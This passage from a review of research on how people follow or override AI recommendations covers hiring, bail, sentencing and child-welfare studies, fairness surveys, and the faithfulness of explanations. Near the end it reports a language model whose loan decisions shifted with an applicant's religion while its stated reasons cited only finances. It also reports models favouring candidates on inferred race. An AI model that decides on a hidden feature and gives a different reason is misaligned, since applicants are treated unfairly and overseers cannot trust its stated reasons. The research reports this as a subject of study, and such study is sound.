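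One exploratory finding does suggest that the direction of bias matters to some people. Participants who later called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype (favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones), but by 49% when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise the familiar kind of bias more easily. Since participants rated the advice after the task, some may have called it unimportant because they had just rejected it.

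About half of the participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices were about 13 percentage points less stereotypical, although no single comparison was significant. The shift depended on the status of the job, with no sign in the analysis that it also depended on the AI's advice, so it may reflect a change in people's own preferences rather than in their reliance on the AI.

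The candidates were equally qualified, so neither following nor overriding the AI was a mistake, and the experiment cannot show over-reliance. It shows how completely people will reproduce an AI's bias when doing so doesn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. People may accept a recommendation as a tie-breaker and still reject one that favours a weaker candidate.

### Three classifiers behind the same screen

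*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) studied gender using a task with right and wrong answers. It used biographies collected by the same method as the BIOS dataset, with names removed but pronouns left in. Participants saw eight biographies at a time and had to pick the four people who held a particular job. The other four held a job that classifiers often confuse with it, and each group of four had equal numbers of men and women. The pairs of jobs were attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher.

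Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a coin flip, a neural network or a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. The screen looked the same for all three and showed no confidence score or explanation. The following figures are averages over the six jobs.

| Source of advice | Its own accuracy | People's accuracy with it | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
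| None | | 58% | |
| Coin flip | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Bag of words | 83% | 72% | 76% |

Random advice influenced people, although Peng and colleagues conclude that it didn't impede them. People working alone would have agreed with about 43% of the wrong advice and 57% of the right advice by coincidence. When they saw the advice, they agreed with 62% of the wrong advice and 75% of the right advice. Their accuracy hardly changed because the advice was right half the time, as in the biography experiment.

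The difference between the two real classifiers is more surprising. People accepted more wrong advice from the bag of words but also did better with it, because they accepted more of its right advice too. One possible reason is that its mistakes resembled those people make anyway. The published agreement rates allow a check. Let *h* be people's accuracy alone, *m* the classifier's accuracy, *O* the share of biographies on which the two agree, and *x* the share of the classifier's mistakes that people would make without advice. Agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, so

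*x* = ½ + (*O* − *h*) / (2(1 − *m*))

The average is about 45% for the neural network and 46% for the bag of words, so coincidence can't explain why people accepted 62% of one classifier's mistakes and 76% of the other's.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust a bag-of-words classifier more because they find it easier to understand. But a list of eight recommendations shows people little about how the classifier works, and the experiment didn't test what they understood. Whatever the reason, reliance can vary between classifiers even when no explanation is shown. This may have affected the loan experiment's comparison between gender charts and university charts, because the charts came from different models.

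Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of women whose job was correctly identified minus the same share for men. A positive number means women's jobs were correctly identified more often. Asterisks mark gaps with p < 0.01.

| Gap in percentage points | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* | +2 |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 | −4 |
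| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| Bag of words alone | +23* | −16* | +4 | −6 |
| People with bag of words | +15* | −16* | +7 | −3 |
| People with coin flip | +7 | −13* | +3 | 0 |

People advised by the bag-of-words model reproduced its gaps for paralegals and surgeons, while those advised by the neural network had small gaps. Peng and colleagues describe the network as having no significant bias, but their table shows that it had significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. A lack of bias in the network therefore can't fully explain why people's gaps were small.

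Each gap is estimated from about 400 women and 400 men, so its standard error is roughly 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two gaps is roughly 5 points. The contrast between the two classifiers is therefore fairly solid, at 12 points for paralegals and 13 for surgeons. The evidence that the bag of words made people biased about surgeons is weaker, because the gap grew from −6 to −16 with the bag of words but also grew to −13 with a coin flip that had no systematic preference for men. The evidence that the network reduced people's own bias is similarly weak, because the coin flip reduced the gap for teachers almost as much.

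None of these figures shows whether people overrode advice about women more often than advice about men. Peng and colleagues report how often people accepted wrong advice by job, not by gender. Biased advice could produce a gender gap in final decisions even if people followed it equally often for women and men.

Their participants who worked alone recognised women and men who were professors almost equally well, but missed men who were teachers 10 points more often than women who were teachers. In the biography experiment, Schoeffer and colleagues found gaps of about 19 points for both kinds of error when the advice came without highlights. The AI's advice may therefore account for most of the gap in demotions, while people's own stereotypes may contribute to the gap in promotions. This is only suggestive, because the biographies were different and picking four people out of eight is a different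 task from judging one at a time.

### Displayed gender and trust

A much smaller experiment tested whether people trust an AI less when it judges women. de Zoeten and Ernst (2025), in *Exploring Trust in Explainable AI Systems*, showed 188 participants at two German universities the profiles of two people looking for a travel companion. Some participants saw two women and the rest saw two men, with all other details the same. Participants said whether the two should travel together, and a mock AI system then always recommended the opposite.

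Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.78 when the system had judged women and, according to the published table, 3.01 when it had judged men (p = 0.087). The 3.01 looks like a misprint, since the overall mean of 2.95 implies about 3.10. With that correction, trust was about 0.3 points higher when the system had judged men. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.7, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. Perceived fairness was nearly identical, at 4.50 and 4.53.

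de Zoeten and Ernst take the lack of significant differences as a sign that people over-rely on AI. They didn't measure reliance, because participants never had the chance to change their recommendation after seeing the AI's. The participants also had no particular reason to suspect that gender had influenced it.

The gender comparison uses ratings given before anyone saw an explanation. All participants then saw how much each characteristic in the profiles had contributed, and average trust rose from 2.95 to 3.67. The published comparisons of these later ratings don't separate profiles of women from profiles of men, so they don't show whether the explanation affected trust differently for the two groups.

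### Raising and lowering risk estimates

People can also depart from advice equally often for two groups but in different directions. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found this in an experiment where 554 lay participants estimated the risk that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Everyone saw the defendant's race, gender, age, type of offence and criminal history, and some also saw a risk score. The score was calculated from age, offence and history, but not race or gender.

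Participants who saw the score gave a different estimate about 59% of the time, for Black and White defendants alike.

| Compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same estimate | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower estimate | 29.2% | 37.2% |

A study that counted departures without recording their direction would have found no difference between the groups. Despite the 8-point differences in direction, race was not a significant predictor once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics. Participants raised the estimate more often for younger defendants, for those accused of violence, and for those with previous arrests, convictions or missed court dates. Black defendants had more of these previous events on average, and the score had already counted them, so participants were in effect counting them twice. Features that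 most people accept as relevant can therefore produce unequal overrides between groups. An explanation that showed how much the score had already added for previous arrests might reduce the double counting, but this experiment didn't include one.

Green and Chen did find a role for race in a second analysis, which compared estimates of the same defendant with and without the score. They used the influence measure (0 for ignoring the score, 1 for adopting it) that Wang and colleagues later applied to bids for rooms. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for both races, at 0.61 and 0.60. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants (p = 0.02), and race remained significant after they adjusted for other characteristics.

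This difference is smaller than it sounds. Scores that exceeded people's estimates were only 11 points of risk higher on average. They raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference of 1.2 points (p = 0.076). But the difference arose even though people saw no explanation and the score didn't use race. In the housing experiment, people gave a price prediction more weight when it disadvantaged Black hosts. The bail results suggest that some of that difference could appear even when nothing on the screen presents race as a reason.

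Participants' departures from the score did not match its errors well. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, participants reached 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone reached 0.807. Their ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been on the defendants they saw. The ten participants who said they followed the score completely did best. Among defendants who did not violate the terms of release, participants with the score predicted a violation for 18.3% of the Black defendants and 9.0% of the White defendants.

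The participants were lay people who didn't observe a hearing and didn't face the consequences of their decisions. The outcomes also depend on police practice, because an arrest counts as a violation whether or not the person committed a crime.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges depart from risk scores far more than most experimental participants do. Green and Chen summarise a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment in every decision about release before trial. The assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Even if every one of these releases followed a recommendation, judges rejected 55 of every 90 recommendations for release, or 61%.

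The assessments had no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky, but judges may still have overridden them at different rates for Black and White defendants. If the scores favoured one group and judges were more lenient with the other, the two effects could cancel out.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) look more closely at Virginia, where courts have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders who score below a cut-off are recommended for a sentence without jail or prison. People just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same risk, so comparing them isolates the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

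Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth predicts reoffending, so young defendants receive high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. Introducing the scores raised the likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 points relative to older defendants. The increase was 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, so judges' discretion prevented about 11 points of the increase.

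Age is unusual among the features discussed so far because judges treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, although it raises the risk score. If an override counts as correct only when the person doesn't reoffend, leniency towards the young will often look like a mistake, even though it may be the decision the judge wanted to make. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say that judges' systematic departures from the score suggest "alternative objectives". They also find no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

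Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though they can't rule out a moderate increase in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in these courts were also more lenient with White defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Judges therefore used their discretion in ways that reduced the scores' disadvantage for young defendants but added to it for Black defendants.

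Even when defendants have identical scores, a difference in how a judge treats Black and White defendants is not necessarily a response to race. Suppose a judge is lenient with anyone whose employer promises in court to hold their job. If 30 of 100 White defendants and 20 of 100 Black defendants with the same score have such an employer, leniency will differ by 10 percentage points, although the judge applies one rule to everyone. A researcher who has data on the scores but not the promises will see only the racial gap. The rule may still be unfair, since employers can discriminate, but the judge would not be reacting to race or to any feature named in an explanation.

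It is also hard to tell whether judges override the scores that are wrong. The scores explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so judges had plenty of mistakes to correct, yet adopting the scores led to no robust fall in reoffending. People in prison have little opportunity to commit the crime that the score predicts, so Stevenson and Doleac didn't measure reoffending by sex offenders, most of whom remained in prison throughout the period studied.

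### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", reports of possible child maltreatment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares their decisions before and after the county introduced a risk tool. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. For cases where the tool's policy called for mandatory screening in, the rate rose for both groups, and slightly more for White children.

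These changes are small and inconsistent with the fear that the tool would lead screeners to investigate more Black families. The tool may not have caused them, because other things may have changed at the same time. Rates by race also combine cases with right and wrong scores, so they can't show whether screeners caught more of the tool's mistakes for one group than for the other. A screener may also know things about a report that a researcher can't see in the records.

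The comparison by race leaves out families' previous contact with public services, another group difference that could matter. The tool uses this contact as an input. Screeners may reasonably accept it as relevant to a child's safety, but relying on it could disadvantage parents who had asked the government for help.

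## Whether a sensitive feature is a good reason to override

A recruiter who sees "she" and "husband" highlighted, and therefore rejects the recommendation "teacher", seems to reason like this:

1. The AI used the person's gender.
2. Gender should not count when deciding what someone's job is.
3. So I should reject the recommendation.

The first premise can be false, because explanations don't always name the features a model used. The next section covers that problem, and this one assumes the premise is true. The second premise could mean that gender doesn't help to predict occupation, or that using it is wrong even if it does help. The conclusion doesn't follow from either meaning, because the AI might have recommended "teacher" without using gender. In the biography experiment, the two classifiers agreed on every case, so the recommendation would always have been the same without gender.

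If the recruiter discounts the AI's reason, she has only the biography to go on, as she would without advice. The biography may persuade her that the woman is a teacher. But with only two occupations to choose from, overriding the AI means giving the opposite answer.

### When highlights should change a decision

If the recruiter only wants to be right, an explanation should change her reliance on a recommendation only if it changes the probability that the recommendation is right. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

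odds(right, given the highlights) = odds(right) × P(highlights | right) / P(highlights | wrong)

If gendered highlights are equally common with right and wrong recommendations, as they were in the gendered condition of the biography experiment, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The highlights could still be evidence about the classifier as a whole. The classifier with gendered words was the weaker of the two, with an F1 score of 0.77 compared with 0.87. The following example treats these scores as accuracies.

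Suppose the recruiter is right 65% of the time on her own. When she and the AI disagree about a choice between two occupations, exactly one of them is right. The cases on which they agree add equally to both scores, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in most of the disagreements. Without further evidence, she should therefore follow either classifier. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are

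*m*/(1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*)/*h*

where *m* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is hers. This gives a probability of 64% for the classifier with gendered words and 78% for the other, so she should follow the first with less confidence.

She may know more about a particular case. Suppose the AI recommends "teacher", but the biography mentions supervising doctoral theses, so she is 80% sure that the woman is a professor. If her confidence is accurate, *h* becomes 0.8 for this case. The AI's chance of being right falls to 46% for the weaker classifier and 63% for the stronger one, so she should override the first and follow the second. In general, she should override when her confidence in her own answer exceeds the AI's accuracy. Gendered highlights can therefore justify some extra overrides, but only when she is between 77% and 87% sure.

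Whether to override also depends on how bad each mistake is. If hiding the advertisement from a professor is twice as bad as showing it to a teacher, she should answer "teacher" only when the probability that the person is a teacher is above two thirds. She would then override the weaker classifier's answer of "teacher", which has a 64% chance of being right, and follow the stronger classifier's, which has a 78% chance.

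Highlights are more useful when they vary from case to case. Suppose a classifier is right in 87 of 100 cases, but relies on gendered words in 20 of the 100 and gets only 12 of those right. A recruiter who would get 13 of those 20 right on her own can expect 75 + 13 = 88 correct answers if she decides them herself and follows the other 80 recommendations. If the classifier were right in 15 of the 20 instead, overriding it would give her two fewer correct answers than following it. Overriding because of a suspicious feature helps only if the AI is less accurate than the person on those cases, and a feature display doesn't show how accurate either of them is.

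### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of reasoning into a standard for experiments. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, her own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. A person's reliance level is the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she goes with its recommendation. She over-relies if this level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

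This differs from the definition of over-reliance used so far, which depends on whether a recommendation turned out to be wrong. By that definition, someone who follows an 87% accurate model over-relies whenever the model is wrong, even if following it was the best decision she could have made. Guo and colleagues also point out a contradiction. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers who count mistakes often find that most of those mistakes came from accepting wrong advice.

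Their framework divides the lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose the recruiter and the classifier with gendered words judge 100 biographies separately.

| | Recruiter right | Recruiter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 51 | 26 |
| **AI wrong** | 14 | 9 |

A recruiter who always follows the AI gets 77 answers right. If the available information were enough to settle all 40 disagreements, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 26 of them and get 91 right. Suppose the recruiter follows the AI in only 20 disagreements, and the AI is right in 14 of them. She is right in 8 of the 20 where she overrides it, so her total is 51 + 14 + 8 = 73.

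An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly 20 times would pick 20 of the 26 cases where it is right, for a total of 51 + 20 + 14 = 85 correct answers. The recruiter therefore loses 6 correct answers by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by 14, the difference between 91 and 77. "Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not unequal treatment.

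Alarm at gendered words can reduce a person's reliance loss if she has been following the AI too often, but it reduces her discrimination loss only if it helps her choose which recommendations to reject. The biography experiment can't be used to calculate either loss because participants gave no initial answers.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either loss. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who were told the AI's accuracy lost less from misjudging when to follow it than people who were shown highlighted words, and lost a similar amount from following it too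 often or too rarely. The main estimates use an upper limit for the ideal decision-maker's score, which can exaggerate these losses, but the conclusions held under a more cautious method.

An ideal decision-maker learns nothing from an explanation because she already knows what the case and the recommendation imply. An explanation can help real people, who don't know this, but only by drawing their attention to evidence they would otherwise miss about whether the recommendation is correct. Mentioning a sensitive attribute provides such evidence only if the AI's accuracy differs when it uses that attribute.

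### Leaving the attribute out

Someone who overrides AI advice because its explanation highlights gender may care more about fairness than accuracy. They may believe that a model is fair if it has no access to the sensitive attribute, an idea researchers call blinding, or "fairness through unawareness". Blinding is easy to define and check, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates and isn't required for them.

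Suppose a model predicts which defendants will offend if a judge releases them before trial. The police arrest Black men for minor violations that they overlook in white men, so the same number of previous arrests is weaker evidence that a Black defendant will offend. In these invented figures, half of the 100 defendants in each group would offend.

| Previous arrests | White, would not offend | White, would offend | Black, would not offend | Black, would offend |
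|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 8 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

A model given only the number of arrests predicts an offence for all 55 defendants with two or three arrests, because 32 of them (58%) would offend. A model also given race predicts an offence only for the white defendants in this group, because 76% of them would offend, compared with 32% of the Black defendants. Both models predict an offence for everyone with four or more arrests and for nobody with fewer than two.

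| Mistakes | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants wrongly predicted to offend | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Black defendants wrongly predicted to offend | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| White defendants wrongly predicted not to offend | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Black defendants wrongly predicted not to offend | 3 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The model that uses race has equal error rates across groups and makes 40 mistakes, compared with 48 for the blind model. With other figures, the model that uses race could have the larger gaps in error rates. But in this example, a feature-based explanation would make the model that uses race look worse than the blind one. For a Black defendant with two arrests, its chart would show race as a reason to expect no offence. A judge who rejects the recommendation because race appears on the chart would keep him in jail. People who want to protect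 a disadvantaged group therefore need to check which way the attribute pushed the prediction, as well as whether it appears on the chart.

The arrest example follows an argument by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) discusses her argument along with evidence on gender. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so risk tools that ignore gender overestimate women's risk. Leaving out a sensitive feature can also matter in medicine. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares two models of diabetes risk and finds that the one that includes race is more accurate. Using the race-blind model changes which Asian and white patients get screened.

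*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the technical literature, cites studies in which omitting sensitive variables lowered accuracy without reducing discrimination. Proxies can carry the same information, as women's colleges did in the loan experiment. Removing the proxies too is not a simple fix, because they may also contain legitimate information about the outcome, as with "dance" in the biographies.

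### Overriding on principle

Some objections to using gender don't depend on error rates. If a lender refuses a woman a loan because women in its data repaid late, she can object that it judged her by what other women did. Her objection would stand even if the lender made just as many mistakes about men. United States lending law follows this view.

The law is less absolute elsewhere. Nyarko and colleagues wrote in 2020 that American governments could classify people by race only through a policy narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and that the test for gender was somewhat weaker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man objected that the court had sentenced him using a COMPAS risk assessment that took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process, partly because gender made the predictions more accurate. It did not decide whether using gender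 violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A person who overrides on principle may knowingly accept some loss of accuracy. The experiments count her override as under-reliance when the recommendation was right, even though accuracy may not have been her goal. The same difficulty arises with the judges in Virginia who were lenient with young defendants. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) estimated the loss of accuracy by building models around the features that survey respondents considered fair. On two real datasets, this approach reduced the fairness of outcomes only slightly, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

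The principle still doesn't justify the opposite answer. If the recruiter answers "professor" because the AI highlighted "she", the woman's gender has influenced the decision. To be consistent, the recruiter could decide from the biography alone or ask for a recommendation from a model that doesn't use gender, but either approach could still lead to "teacher".

Someone who applies the principle consistently should also object when gender helps a person. The additional overrides in the biography experiment mostly concerned men and could reflect such objections, but as noted earlier, they may have had a different cause.

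An experimenter could test whether people override on principle or because they doubt the AI's accuracy by telling some participants that recommendations with gendered highlights are right 87% of the time. People who doubted the AI's accuracy should then override less, while those acting on principle should override just as often. The experiments described so far didn't do this, but several surveys have asked similar questions about hypothetical systems.

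### Why people reject a feature

In an early survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether a bail tool could fairly use certain features, and then whether it could if they made its predictions more accurate. According to Nyarko and colleagues, acceptance rose from 21% to 42% for race and from 26% to 55% for gender. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, give 17% as the starting figure for race. By either figure, many respondents changed their minds about race, but more than half still rejected it. Some may have objected on principle, and others may not have believed that race would improve the predictions.

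Grgić-Hlača and colleagues examined the reasons more closely in their later survey of COMPAS inputs. Respondents rated each of the ten inputs for fairness and for eight properties on a seven-point scale. The researchers then estimated how much a one-point increase in each property's rating changed the odds that a respondent would call the input fair.

| Property of the input | Odds multiplied by |
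|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Possible to assess reliably | 1.27 |
| Under the person's control | 1.18 |
| Private | 0.95 |
| Can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Can result from membership of a protected group | 1.03 (not significant) |

Relevance affects whether people call an input fair far more than any other property does. If someone has a 50% chance of calling an input fair, one more point of relevance raises this to 71%, while one more point of control raises it only to 54%. About 95% of the Mechanical Turk respondents accepted the current charges as a fair input, and 94% accepted the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% accepted the criminal history of family and friends, which a defendant can't control and may seem to have little to do with that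 person.

The two properties closest to discrimination made no clear difference. Similarly, participants in the loan experiment did not find charts that listed universities more unfair. But none of the ten inputs was race or gender, so the results don't show that people judge a sensitive attribute the same way. Relevance ratings are also hard to separate from fairness ratings, because a person who dislikes an input may call it irrelevant to justify rejecting it.

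A single formula using the eight ratings predicted respondents' fairness judgements with 87% to 88% accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly weigh the properties the same way but disagree about which features have them. If so, evidence could settle some disputes. Someone who rejects a feature as irrelevant might accept it after learning that it predicts the outcome, at least if she means statistically irrelevant.

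Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience with bail decisions also influenced which features people considered fair. One judge may therefore be alarmed by a highlighted word that another finds reasonable. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports a sample of 329.

### When blinding harms the group it should protect

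Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people oppose using race and gender on principle or because they expect bad results. They asked a representative sample of 1,009 American adults to choose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial, one that used race and one that did not. Half of the respondents answered the same question about gender.

Among respondents given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% the gender-blind one. Many called the use of race immoral. Other respondents first read a short passage about experts who believed that blinding could lead to worse outcomes for Black or female defendants. The race passage gave Mayson's argument about arrests, and the gender passage said that women were less likely to commit violent crimes.

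On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other), the average answer rose to nearly zero after the passage. The change was clear for race (p < 0.001) and less certain for gender (p = 0.048). Samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers responded similarly. An average near zero means respondents had become divided or indifferent, so the passage didn't persuade most people that a tool should use race.

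Another group saw figures instead of the passage. The blind tool always released half of the defendants in each group, while the other tool released between 30% and 70% of the Black or female defendants. Support for using race or gender increased with the share of these defendants that the other tool released. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind one, answers were almost the same as when people had no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people had already assumed using race would hurt Black defendants.

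For race, none of these figures was as persuasive as the passage. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that respondents found its example easier to relate to. The passage also presented only one side and ended with the claim that the blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race", so respondents may have inferred which answer was expected.

When respondents had to choose between two reasons for blinding, most still chose the principle of treating people as individuals. Avoiding harm to Black or female defendants was the choice of 25% of those given no further information and 32% of the others. The passage changed this minority's preferences most, but it also made the majority more open to using race.

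### Choosing between imperfect systems

Harrison and colleagues found more resistance to using race. Each of their 502 Mechanical Turk participants compared two flawed bail models. For example, one model might ignore race but wrongly deny bail to 45% of one racial group and 24% of the other, while the second model used race and wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group. Other pairs involved gaps in accuracy or in the share of defendants granted bail.

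Nyarko and colleagues report that participants generally preferred the blind model even when it led to gaps in accuracy or bail rates, but were split when the alternative was equal rates of wrongful denial. On every trade-off, a noticeable share strongly preferred each side. For most trade-offs, participants preferred a human judge to either model, even when they considered a model unbiased.

The two studies are compatible if people accept a model's use of race only when they have a reason to believe it will correct an injustice. Harrison and colleagues showed participants the models' error rates without explaining how the gaps arose, and randomly chose which group was worse off. In the passage by Nyarko and colleagues, the explanation was that the police had treated Black men unfairly and that a model blind to race would repeat the mistake.

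The causes of a gap also matter in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The study's 85 participants, most of whom had some training in computing, rated systems that detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three joint systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

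When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated joint systems with equal accuracy as fairer. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint system that preserved the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the system with equal average accuracy, but the evidence that they preferred it to the system with high accuracy for both races was weaker. The preference for keeping the gap was clearer when the race with higher accuracy had less training data. In that case, a lack of data could not explain the other race's lower accuracy, so participants may have concluded that its cancers were harder to detect.

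Tong and colleagues wanted to study differences in base rates (how common cancer is in each group), but they showed participants accuracies instead because they feared base rates would be confusing. For example, if only 1% of a group has cancer, a system that always predicts "no cancer" is 99% accurate. The study therefore shows how people react to differences in accuracy, and only indirectly how they would react to differences in risk.

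It is also odd to call accuracies of 88% and 78% fairer than 88% for everyone, since nobody gains from the lower figure. Participants may have treated the original accuracies as a reference point, as Tong and colleagues suggest, or they may have doubted that the better system was possible. Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met all the inclusion criteria, and the analysis treated ratings by the same person as independent. The result is best read as a sign that people don't always equate fairness with equality.

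### From opinions to overrides

Participants in these surveys weren't asked to accept or reject a recommendation about a particular person. They were mostly asked which system a court or hospital should use, and that choice doesn't determine what to do with a recommendation they have already received. A judge may want her court to buy a race-blind tool and still follow the one it has, because she knows of no better evidence about the defendant. In the loan experiment, participants noticed that gender had counted against women and approved fewer of them anyway.

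Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that people may judge fairness differently when they face a real decision. The reasons people give for their judgments may also be unreliable. Many of the respondents Nyarko and colleagues surveyed chose the race-specific tool after reading that blinding a tool to race could harm Black defendants, but almost none clearly said they chose it because it would release more Black defendants. They wrote about better predictions. Similarly, a participant who explains an override by saying that gender is irrelevant may object to its use on principle, and one who cites a principle may mainly expect the recommendation to harm women.

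## Whether explanations name the features a model used

A recruiter who rejects a recommendation because the explanation highlights "she", or accepts one because it highlights only "research", assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the features the model used. An explanation that looks relevant can mislead by omitting a sensitive feature the model used, or by naming an innocent-looking feature that acts as a proxy for a sensitive one. In the second case, the explanation may still be faithful.

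### Omitted features and named proxies

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give an example of omission. They asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income. It approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would have read a sensible financial argument.

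Suppose a lender's scoring formula doesn't contain race but contains a proxy for it, a 40-point deduction for anyone who lives in a certain zip code. If 70 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 White applicants live there, the deduction lowers Black applicants' scores by 28 points on average and White applicants' scores by 4. A chart that shows "zip code: −40" is faithful because it matches the formula exactly, but it can't reveal the link between zip code and race, which comes from where people live.

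The two problems also need different tests. Changing the applicant's religion exposed the omission, but changing only the applicant's race would not change the result of the zip code formula. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes this objection to tests that change a protected attribute and hold everything else constant, and instead compares applicants from different groups with similar finances.

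American credit law addresses omission more directly. When a lender uses a scoring system to deny credit, the reasons it gives must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and it may not leave out a principal reason. Without this rule, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a lender could give a harmless reason for a denial based on a protected characteristic. A notice that names the zip code would seem to comply.

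When a language model explains a decision, it can be hard to tell whether a feature it names mattered in itself or stood in for one it left out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Several models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. A model that gave the alumni network as its reason would be naming something that affected the decision, but it would be omitting race if it had inferred race from the college. The researchers think the models did infer race, because the gap shrank when they neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race using a separate set of texts.

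### Four ways to highlight words

Highlighting methods can show different words for the same prediction. *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) compared four of these methods on a classifier that detects gender stereotypes in short texts. The classifier was based on BERT, an older language model, and had an F1 score of 0.71. For texts the classifier had correctly labelled as stereotypes, three crowd workers each highlighted the words that made the text stereotypical. At least two workers agreed on some of the words in 1,328 texts.

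The researchers then measured how much each method's words overlapped with the words those workers agreed on. They divided the number of words shared by both sets by the number of different words that appeared in at least one set. If the workers agreed on "women" and "nurturing" and a method chose "nurturing", "home" and "cook", the overlap would be one word out of four, or 25%.

| Method | How it scores a word | Overlap with workers |
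|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the predictions for damaged copies of the text | 32.4% |
| SHAP | Estimates the word's contribution from predictions with words removed or changed | 37.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the prediction's sensitivity to the word on the way from a blank input to the real text | 36.5% |
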